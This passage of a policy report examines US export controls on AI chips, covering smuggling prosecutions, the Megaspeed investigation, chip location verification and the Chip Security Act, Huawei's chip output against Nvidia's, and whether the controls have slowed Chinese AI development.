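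The letter conflicted with the policy that the disclaimer seemed to promise, but it did not violate the executive order itself. The disclaimer limits what that section authorizes, and Commerce relied on older export laws. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. A company that hears this from the head of the agency has little reason to treat the framework as optional.

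Even "licensing" may be too generous a term, because a company that applies to export chips has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal, while a developer deciding whether to launch a model had none of these. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started work on one missing piece, a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Their draft would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account of the tests, the June jailbreak would score very low on added ability.

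Anthropic released the next versions on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went to the general public and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, much as in June. BIS does not publish is-informed letters, so the public would learn of one sent to another developer only from the company or a leak. Anthropic announced the letter it received within hours because it had to tell customers why the models had stopped working.

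## Smuggling, detection and penalties

AI chip smuggling usually begins with a sale that looks legal. Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which sell servers to distributors and data centers. Someone further down the supply chain then ships the servers to a buyer without the required license. By then the chips may have passed through several companies in several countries.

### How violations come to light

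Exporters do most of the checking. BIS publishes a list of red flags, such as a buyer whose business has no obvious use for the product. In May 2025 it added red flags for AI hardware, including a data center that can't show it has enough power to run the servers it has ordered. A seller who notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping, keep records for five years, and produce them if BIS demands them.

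These checks get weaker as the chips move further from the manufacturer. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed the diversion happened after server makers had built his company's chips into complete systems. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him as saying that "knowing your end users is a real problem". Sellers also have a commercial reason not to look too hard, because they lose the sale if a check finds a problem.

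BIS can send an officer to the buyer's site for an end-use check. Before BIS grants a license, the officer checks whether the buyer is what it claims to be. After delivery, the officer checks whether the goods are there. BIS made roughly 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, covering every kind of controlled product. The host government has to allow the visit, and in China its officials arrange and attend it. A check also shows only where the servers are on the day of the visit.

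Until November 2026, BIS often didn't know which buyers to check, because most sales to countries such as Malaysia needed no license and so no application named them. The new license requirements for Malaysia and four other countries should give it more names to check.

Other cases start with a tip from an employee or a competitor, a bank's report of a suspicious payment, or customs data. BIS agents investigate, often with the FBI or Homeland Security, and the Justice Department decides whether to bring criminal charges.

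### Enforcement staff and penalties

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before but less than the $303 million the administration had requested. The money pays for licensing and rule writing as well as enforcement. In March 2026, prosecutors brought a smuggling case involving servers worth more than ten times that amount.

By public counts from 2024 and 2025, BIS had about 150 enforcement agents and about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in 2025 that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, the focus of most concern about diversion. BIS may have hired more staff after its budget grew.

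| Penalty | When it applies | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | The violation was willful | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation |
| Civil fine | Any violation, even an honest mistake | About $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Denial of export privileges | BIS orders it | A ban on taking part in exports subject to the EAR |

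BIS sometimes imposes the maximum fine. In February 2026, the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking machines worth about $126 million to China's SMIC without licenses.

A fine of twice a shipment's value may not deter a smuggler much. If BIS catches one shipment in ten, the expected fine is 20 percent of a shipment's value. The eight H200s in a server cost about $240,000 at $30,000 each, and by October 2026 such a server sold in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $850,000. Even after paying for the rest of the server and several middlemen, a smuggler could make far more than the expected fine. Prison is a stronger threat, but mainly to people whom American police or a cooperating government can arrest. A buyer who stays in China faces little risk of either penalty.

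In a joint statement in November, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling worth billions of dollars. They also claimed an "eighteen-fold increase" in monetary penalties over the Biden administration, without giving the totals. Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million in 2023, so eighteen times the previous administration's total would be at least $5.4 billion. The departments may have been comparing something else, such as average fines.

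### Estimates of how many chips reached China

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips, and the main estimates measure different things.

| Source | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000 | Press reports of smuggling deals and other public evidence |
| Financial Times | Three months in spring and summer 2025 | At least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips | Sales contracts, company filings and interviews |
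| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | About 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million | Evidence on diverted shipments and on resale in China |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power. A B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so 660,000 H100-equivalents could be far fewer than 660,000 chips. The Financial Times figure of $1 billion in three months is a minimum based on the deals its reporters could document. At $30,000 to $60,000 per chip, that amount would buy about 17,000 to 33,000 chips.

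The CNAS estimate describes conditions before the H20 ban and the arrival of Blackwell chips, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Epoch AI's estimate is the most useful of the three because it covers a longer period and gives a range, though the upper bound is more than five times the lower. The three estimates also aren't fully independent, since researchers draw on many of the same news stories and court records.

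None of these figures covers 2026. H200 server prices in mainland China tripled over the year to October. This could mean that smuggling had become harder, but rising demand and a worldwide memory shortage could also have raised prices.

### Three prosecutions

Prosecutors in Texas announced the first of these cases on December 8, 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and related charges, after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in the wider investigation, which led to charges against two other men.

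On the same day, the president announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. Hsu had no license, so the change did not give him a defense. But it made the case harder to explain to the public, because prosecutors were describing the chips as a serious danger in Chinese hands while the White House was preparing to approve their sale.

In a much smaller Florida case from November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with a conspiracy that had allegedly sent 400 A100s to China. They said law enforcement had stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s, but most of the chips had already left. The group had allegedly received about $3.9 million from China.

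The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other men. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of a smuggling scheme, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The prosecutors also alleged that the men had deceived Supermicro's compliance auditors. Supermicro was not a defendant. If the allegations are true, a site inspection can fail even when the inspectors are looking for smuggling, because the people being inspected have time to prepare.

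### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore computing company that BIS listed in November 2026, had been a major buyer of Nvidia hardware. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted restricted chips to China, which is different from renting them to Chinese customers in Southeast Asia.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice gave this timeline in their joint statement:

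- **2024:** Commerce opens an investigation after its own monitoring picks up suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect a Megaspeed site and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- **Afterwards:** The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

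EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce suspended its inquiry so that the criminal investigation could proceed. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged Megaspeed as of early December 2026.

BIS listed the company about 17 months after the inspection. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed during that time, but other suppliers had no public warning. The departments have not explained the delay. Prosecutors sometimes ask an agency to wait so that a suspect doesn't destroy evidence, but Megaspeed had known it was under investigation since agents questioned its chief executive. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of the matter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

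"Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Under the Export Control Reform Act, willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose civil penalties and deny export privileges.

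In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, had never given Alice Huang confidential information and had not thought she was a spy. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". That denial is carefully limited to what Nvidia believed. The EAR's definition of "knowledge" is broader than belief, so investigators will want to know what warnings Nvidia received and when. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters Commerce sent to Nvidia about Megaspeed.

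Huang conceded the general point to the committee, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In May 2025, Fortune reported, he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. A system that heavy can still be moved in a shipping container, and smugglers can also deal in smaller servers.

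Senators from both parties attacked Huang's account. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, warned of a possible "cover-up", and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren spoke of a "huge national security scandal", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

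### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification would let a manufacturer or the government check where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The server measures how long the reply takes. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

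The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Light in ordinary optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance through fiber | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
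| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

A cautious verifier would use the figure in the last column, because radio links and some newer fibers carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance, since cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and a chip replies within 10 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip can't be there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. Someone who wanted to hide the chip's location could delay the reply or route it through a third country, but either would only make the chip look farther away.

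The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was on the Vietnamese side, or less than a millisecond using the more cautious speed. Signing the message and passing it through ordinary network equipment could use much of that time. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, but the method generally gives a country or region rather than an address.

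A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a firewall, so a missing response gives investigators a lead but doesn't prove the chip was smuggled. The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could respond from somewhere else. A verified location also doesn't show who is using the chip. A developer in Beijing could rent a server in Malaysia over the internet, and the server would still pass every check.

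### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location checking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's main provision, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to reliably verify whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

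The bill allows inspections and statements by companies as well as signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Commerce would choose among them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Supermicro indictment somewhat supports that objection. If Commerce chose company statements alone, the law would add little to the paperwork that exporters already collect.

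On December 8, 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill. The bill takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, so the chip measure has a much better chance of becoming law than it had as a separate bill.

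### Nvidia's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to questions about this.

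Other evidence supports Foster. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology was readily available, and two sources said that Alphabet already uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia has since released Fleet Intelligence, software that helps verify a chip's identity and location. However, Alphabet runs its own data centers, so its experience doesn't show that tracking would work against an owner who wants to hide its chips.

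Nvidia's second objection is about security. In August 2025 it wrote that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a number and the server cannot control the chip. But Nvidia had some reason to connect location checks with kill switches, because Foster's original proposal in 2025 would also have prevented unlicensed chips from starting up. That feature is close to a kill switch, and would do much more damage than a location check would if a hacker gained control of it.

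Nvidia also fears losing customers. In summer 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over claims that its H20 chip had location tracking and a remote shutdown function (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Beijing's warnings still hurt sales. Huang told the Senate that not every customer or country would accept Fleet Intelligence. Supporters of the bill reply that reliable checks could increase sales by speeding up export approvals. Three companies made this argument in a letter to Congress, according to an NBC report relayed by Sputnik (*美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*, 2026). The companies develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit.

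Huang's remark also supports making the checks mandatory. Honest data center operators may voluntarily install tracking software to reassure Nvidia or their insurers, but a buyer who plans to send the servers to China will refuse it, and a seller with no legal duty to require it may make the sale anyway.

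## What the controls have done to AI development in China

BIS has given several aims for its chip controls, and they are not all consistent. In October 2022 it wanted to keep China from getting advanced chips, building supercomputers with them and making its own advanced semiconductors. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said the month before that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The December 2024 rules focused on slowing China's chip industry. In January 2026 BIS defended H200 sales as good for American technology, and in November it restricted rented chips to limit the computing power Chinese companies have for frontier AI.

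CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are mainly about AI, not semiconductors, because advanced AI systems need so much computing power. On that view, the controls work only if China gets fewer good chips, its developers have less computing power as a result, their models fall behind, and its military gains less from them. The evidence gets weaker at each step. Analysts can estimate chip production fairly well, and anyone can test a published model, but outsiders can hardly tell how much the controls have held back the Chinese military.

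### Computing power in the two countries

Estimates of the American advantage in AI computing power range from about 2:1 to 9:1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about 9:1, and *America and China*, Dan Wang's November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, puts it at roughly 7:1.

Two other estimates show a much smaller gap between China and the United States. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who estimates that China has 21 percent of the world's computing capacity and the United States has 46 percent. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centers building by building and finds over 24 gigawatts of capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States.

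The estimates can all be roughly right because they count different things. Data centers also run websites, storage and office software, and a weaker chip does fewer calculations with the same electricity. Wu's figure probably includes ordinary servers. The higher ratios are more relevant to AI, but they depend on chip totals that nobody has counted directly. Everlyn and colleagues note that even published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

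Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, tried to measure a single site in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment on satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and from that estimated that the computers in four buildings could use a total of 286 megawatts. For the three buildings that seemed to be running, they assumed the mix of Huawei chips that was on sale about four months before each one opened.

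The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centers in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. The images show the cooling towers, but the chips are inferred, and the estimate would change considerably if some racks held Nvidia hardware.

### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

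*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The full report by Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. At the end of the uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, it would produce 6 percent of Nvidia's total computing power.

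Epoch AI worked out Huawei's production from its memory supplies, since each kind of chip needs a different kind of memory. The last column below converts the chips to H100-equivalents using their TPP. Rounding makes the total slightly lower than Epoch AI's.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | About 380,000 |
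| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | About 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | About 40,000 |

More than 40 percent of Huawei's computing power for the year depends on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. In 2025, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*.

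Sales data offer a partial check on the 1.5 million total. *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a post by the investment firm AdValorem that cites Reuters, reports that the research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, up 86 percent from a year earlier. The figures are compatible, though Huawei would have to speed up in the second half to reach the total.

BIS's estimate of at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025 looks far too low against the same data. IDC counted more than 300,000 shipped in the first six months, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for the full year. BIS may have counted only what Chinese foundries could make, which would exclude the many 910C processor dies that reportedly came from TSMC.

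Chip for chip, Huawei's newest processor is weaker than the one it replaces:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | About 12,000 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 54,000 | 8,000 |

Huawei's 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and its 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because it now relies more on SMIC, whose less mature process leaves more defects. A smaller die is less likely to contain one. In a simple model where defects fall at random, the share of working dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the die's area in square centimeters. With 0.3 defects per square centimeter, an invented but plausible figure, about 14 percent of the large dies would work and 30 percent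 of the small ones.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Controls on lithography machines keep SMIC from catching up quickly, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030.

Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910C chips, which have a combined TPP of about 4.6 million, compared with 2.6 million for a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s. This approach works for a customer with plenty of chips and electricity, but it uses more than five Huawei chips for every Nvidia chip.

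Software is a further handicap. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Chinese chips are used more for running finished models than for training them. Domestic chips have more than half the Chinese market, but Nvidia still dominates frontier training (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

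### Why memory limits Huawei's output

High-bandwidth memory is scarcer than processor dies, which SMIC could probably make enough of. SemiAnalysis estimated that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, and it expected total advanced capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026.

Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before BIS restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects China's main memory maker, CXMT, to grow from just 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, but CXMT has to supply more than one Chinese chip designer.

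Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone into two factors:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined advantage | About 200 times | About 100 times |

China's memory supply catches up considerably, but Nvidia's chips meanwhile do far more with each gigabyte, so Huawei stays at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

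These forecasts depend on guesses about CXMT's factories and Huawei's share of their output. They look worst for Huawei when measured by TPP. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers, Huawei's total is forecast to rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. Huawei has also already shown with the 950PR that it can build a useful chip around slower memory.

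High-bandwidth memory is the clearest case of a control having an effect. Chinese companies could buy it freely until a known date, and afterwards Huawei had to ration it, smuggle it or design around it. A worldwide shortage has made it even harder to get, but the shortage affects Nvidia too.

### How far the best models trail

China trails the United States by much more in computing power than in models. Wang's essay puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts, and Brookings puts the Chinese lag at "several months or more".

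The measured gap between Chinese and American models ranges from small to very large, depending on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, reached the level of an earlier closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

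In July, British and American government testers found a much bigger difference in hacking ability. Their evaluation, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), used tests such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). That gap didn't last. In October, The Next Web reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on a hacking test on which its predecessor had scored 33 percent, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training data.

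All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves or, like Anthropic with Mythos 5.1, offer them only to selected partners, so the real American lead may be somewhat longer.

Chinese developers say that a lack of chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because its training had used less computation. Lin Junyang, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could spend heavily on research for its next generation of models.

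The prices that Chinese buyers pay for H200 servers suggest that the chip shortage is real. Developers' own complaints are less reliable evidence, because blaming chips excuses a weaker model and strengthens a request for state support.

### Why a short lag doesn't show that the controls failed

A large difference in computing power produces only a modest delay when the whole field is moving fast. Suppose two developers use the same methods, but one has r times as much computing power, and both increase theirs by a factor of g each year. The weaker one reaches the other's present level after this many months:

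Delay = 12 × ln(r) ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Parrack puts a leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one, smaller than the national ratio of nine to one. With these figures, the formula gives a delay of nine to eleven months. Even the national ratio would give only 16 to 19 months.

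The observed six to nine months is therefore a little shorter than the difference in computing power would predict, and several things can explain the rest:

- **Distillation.** Copying abilities from American models saves Chinese companies some of the work of discovering how to produce them.
- **Rented chips.** In October 2026 the Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that foreign cloud services would give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s that year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is more than Huawei's whole production for 2026. The November rule may prevent much of the growth.
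- **Chips that arrived earlier.** Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000. Smuggled chips add to that stock.
- **Efficient training.** DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the computation behind Llama 3.1 405B. It published its methods, though, so American companies can use them too, on more chips.

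A chip shortage also takes time to affect finished models. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after BIS restricted the H800s it had used to train the model, and Huawei was still using foreign memory in 2026. Chinese developers have not yet had to work with only the chips the current rules would leave them.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls affect an entire industry more easily than a single training run. A government or large company can usually gather enough chips for one impressive model, but it is much harder to run thousands of experiments at once while also serving hundreds of millions of users and training the next model. By Parrack's numbers, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China even if their models were equally good.

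If supporters of the controls treat a large gap as proof that the controls work and a small gap as a sign only that they need more time, no result could count against the controls. A fairer test is whether a Chinese model can match the best American models at release after training on Chinese chips and without American models' outputs. No Chinese model has clearly done this so far. But if Chinese models keep pace for several more years while the chip stockpiles run down, it will become hard to argue that the controls just need more time.

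### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Supporters of the H200 sales make the main argument against the controls, which is that cutting off American chips gives Huawei the customers, revenue and programmers it needs to catch up. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei executive Eric Xu said export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain, which supports part of this argument. The newsletter Geopolitechs describes how this might end in "de-Nvidia-fication", with customers used to local suppliers and developers tied to Chinese software.

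The usual reply is that Beijing wanted to replace American chips anyway. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 came with a goal of meeting 70 percent of its chip demand domestically by 2025. Both predate the AI chip controls by years. On this view, American sales only give China more computing power while it builds its own industry. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued that exporting Nvidia's Hopper chips would add to China's supply but "likely do little to slow China's indigenization efforts".

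Nvidia's revenue is hard to reconcile with a simple version of either argument. Its annual reports show that sales to China, including Hong Kong, nearly tripled from $5.8 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later. Sales grew under the first two rounds of controls because Nvidia kept designing chips that met the rules. China's share of the company's revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent, mainly because sales elsewhere grew faster.

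The biggest change came after BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025. That October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports a broader count by IDC, in which Nvidia still had the largest share of data center AI chips in the first half of 2026. IDC counts units, so a weak card counts as much as a powerful one. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in that period, 44 percent fewer than a year before.

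The substitution argument is probably right that the controls increased demand for Chinese chips. Beijing had promoted domestic chips for years, but private companies bought Nvidia's until American rules made the supply unreliable. Cambricon's sales rose sharply only after the controls tightened.

Selling more chips would not necessarily reverse the process, because Beijing began restricting purchases itself. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a card Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Beijing then held back most of the H200s that Washington had approved. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat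 to both geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance.

Beijing might not have acted the same way without the controls, since a government whose supplier has cut it off several times has good reason to avoid depending on that supplier. But whatever caused the policy, another American concession is unlikely to end it.

The limit on supply matters more in the short term. If Huawei can't get enough memory, more customers won't help it make more chips this year, and an H200 sold to Alibaba mostly adds to China's computing power instead of replacing an Ascend. In the longer term, revenue pays for factories and research. According to Geopolitechs, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Huawei had three chip plants under construction. The case against the controls is therefore stronger for the 2030s than for the next few years.

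### Separating the controls from other causes

The comparisons above show that China has less AI computing power, but they don't show how much of the difference the controls caused. Lower spending is another possible explanation. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, an average of less than $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in one year, an average of more than $160 billion each. China would probably trail in computing power even if it could buy any chip.

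The two causes also affect each other. Tencent said in 2025 that it was spending less than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips, so the controls caused some of the low spending. But American laboratories raise money more easily when their models lead, and part of that lead may be unrelated to export policy.

Economists have had more success estimating the cost to American companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024) compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar suppliers whose customers did not. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls didn't cover. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what overall market movements would predict, a combined loss of about $130 billion, and their profits, employment and bank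 borrowing also fell. The paper found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with buyers in the United States or friendly countries.

That study covers controls on named customers in many industries, so it doesn't measure the effect of the AI chip rules alone. Nvidia is unusual because demand for its chips has exceeded supply, and it could sell other customers most of the chips that China didn't buy. The main exceptions were products it had designed for China, such as the H20.

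A similar comparison is hard to make for Chinese AI because the controls apply to the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected group to compare against. RAND's conclusion that the controls have "substantially slowed" Chinese progress is therefore an informed judgment, rather than a measurement, of how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

A narrower test will be possible when the stockpile of foreign memory runs out, because one input will disappear at a roughly known time while demand stays high. If the memory control works as Epoch AI expects, Huawei's production of chips with high-bandwidth memory in 2027 will depend on how much memory Chinese factories and smugglers can supply. If production rises much faster than CXMT's memory output, either Huawei has found better ways to use its memory or far more foreign memory is getting through than the estimates assume.
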